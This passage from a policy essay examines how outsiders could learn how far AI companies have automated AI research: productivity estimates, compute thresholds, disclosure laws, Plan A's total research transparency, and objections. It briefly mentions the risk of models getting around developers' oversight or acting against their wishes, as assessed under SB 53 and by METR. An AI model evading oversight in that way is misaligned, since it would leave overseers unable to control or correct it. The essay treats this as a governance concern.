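A disagreement about Anthropic's productivity figures shows the problem. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at only about a fivefold acceleration of research labour. A reported fourfold gain would therefore be reassuring if Anthropic is right and alarming if Redwood is. By November, when METR found progress about twice as fast, Anthropic's staff reported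 a roughly 12-fold gain, which lies between the two estimates.

Toner and colleagues still think better data would help, and some of their suggestions could help distinguish between the models. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work that AI can't do, that would support the expanding-pie model. Outsiders could also watch how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to coming up with ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 the CSET group knew of no benchmarks for the last two, though Epoch AI's InnovationEval has since tested whether agents can invent a new training method.

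The most useful measurement for judging the gap between automating research and automating robotics would be how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If automated researchers produce AI that learns from very little data, robotics could follow quickly, as Cotra expects. Governments would have more time to respond if each new job still required a lot of data or slow trial and error.

### What AI researchers expected

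In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The share is lower in the detailed results. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The researchers' reasons were mostly the ones Kokotajlo gives, plus the shortage of chips.

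The group was divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. A precise limit can miss the danger. A rule based on a coding test, for example, might catch a harmless programming assistant but miss a model that is mediocre at coding and excellent at choosing experiments. Researchers also worried that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

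Transparency was more popular than fixed limits, though the paper is inconsistent about how popular. According to its summary, almost all participants favoured transparency, but in the results only five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often saying so unprompted. Both could be true, since a person can want transparency and fixed limits. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more information about internal models, and keeping people in meaningful control.

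These proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments well-informed people find convincing.

### Why training computation is a weak signal

Governments have often used training computation to decide which models to regulate, because it seemed easier to measure than ability. This made sense when the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of that computation. Epoch AI notes that developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's output), and that rules based on computation often leave these methods out.

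On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

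Outsiders can see roughly how much Anthropic spends, but this reveals little about how it uses its computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, or around 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest could have gone to customers, experiments or automated researchers.

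A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. A model that needs 10^26 operations to train today could be trained with 10^25 in about two years if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, or in one year if they become ten times more efficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

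Even a perfect record of training computation would not reveal whether people or AI had done the research.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than computation does, but it doesn't reflect anything done to the model after that stage. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

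In the exchange over loss, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own charts, which include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The public learned of the November model within about a month of its appearance, but only because Anthropic chose to publish the charts.

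### What each disclosure regime would reveal

Under existing rules, outsiders mostly learn how a company manages risk or what it is about to release. Newer proposals would give some outsiders information about the research itself.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders would learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | How a company says it manages risks from internal models | When it publishes or updates its policy |
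| US voluntary framework | In use, with few public details | Officials can examine leading models | Up to 30 days before release |
| Amodei's proposals | Partly adopted by Anthropic | Evaluators see internal work; the public sees what they publish | Evaluators during the work, the public later |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | A federal regulator sees test results, and perhaps internal work | After the law takes effect |
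| Plan A | Proposal | Nearly everything AI researchers see | At the same time as the researchers |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. But a company could comply without telling the public how much of its research AI does. The CSET report finds that early transparency laws do little to reveal such figures. SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more, because most older protections cover only illegal conduct, and automating AI research in secret could be legal.

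The US framework gives officials more access but the public almost none. It comes from an executive order of June 2026 that disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, since the government has used export controls to force one company to withdraw models and has persuaded another to limit a release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Access is tied to a release date, so a company might not have to show anyone a model it never planned to release.

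*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would cover internal models. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If evaluators could report during the wait, outsiders would learn about the model before it accelerated research. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

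The public would still depend on periodic reports. Under an earlier Anthropic framework, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. If research moved at twice its ordinary pace, a year's worth of ordinary progress could happen between two risk reports.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may be too late to catch a model already doing research inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft,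 would place government evaluators inside companies, so it has the best chance of revealing automated research. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

A narrower proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have each company log what its chips are doing and publish the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66% normally and 20% if the company has agreed to slow down. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could exploit loopholes in the basic method, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

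Much would depend on what counts as improving capabilities. A coding tool built for customers could also speed up the company's researchers, and safety research can produce better training methods. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that accelerates AI. A broad definition makes cheating harder but could discourage safety research if that research counts toward the limit on capabilities research.

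### Plan A and total research transparency

The most open of these proposals is Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI jointly, so that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. Under "total research transparency", everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. The models' weights (the numbers that training produces) would remain inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

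In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) supports the idea because of her experience at METR. For a report on risks at several AI companies, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

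Scientists with full access could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and could read the research records to see which ideas had come from AI. Rivals would have the expertise and the incentive to point out when a company broke the rules. The internal gap would almost disappear, though the participants in CSET's workshop might still disagree about what to conclude from the records.

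Cotra considers Plan A very difficult to achieve. It would destroy much of the value of companies' trade secrets and give up a large part of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which is what METR is trying to develop. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is far from opening each country's research to the other.

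Anthropic's figures on computation raise another problem. According to backslashN, Plan A assumed that sharing algorithms would be safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. On the assumptions above, about 23,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and about 2,300 could perform 10^25. As published algorithms improved, governments would have to find and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

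### Objections and replies

Companies object mainly that disclosure would help their rivals. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for the same reason. Chan and colleagues accept that some figures are sensitive, especially how a company uses its chips. They suggest that companies report these confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. But totals might hide the most important development. If one of five companies tripled its pace of research and the others didn't change, the average would rise by only 40%.

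McCandlish grants that publishing Anthropic's training figures hurts the company competitively, but argues that the public's need to know now outweighs this harm. The argument is easier to accept for a rough figure than for details of a method. Rivals can't copy an algorithm from the statement that a model used fewer than 10^26 operations, though they might learn that an approach needing less compute exists.

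Disclosure could also help attackers, since a list of everything AI agents may do without approval could show them where to start. A company could publish a summary instead, such as whether any agent can change production code without human review. Evaluators could check the full list privately, although that would make them targets for spies too.

Toner and colleagues at CSET warn that strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues suggest making informal requests where possible, and combining detailed reports to the government with general ones to the public. But if disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish figures that attract investors and withhold the rest. It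 might also understate automation if it feared regulation.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and more of its models would newly fall under the rules. That is some evidence against a selfish motive, but a large company like Anthropic could still afford evaluators and regular reports much more easily than a start-up could.

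Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. This objection is a reason for people outside the industry to write the rules and choose the evaluators. Anthropic's earlier framework partly addresses the problem by proposing a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't pick the most lenient one.

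In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should also publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. Other scientists could then distinguish a thorough investigation from a friendly one and reach their own conclusions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, the public has to trust both the evaluators' judgement and whoever chose them.
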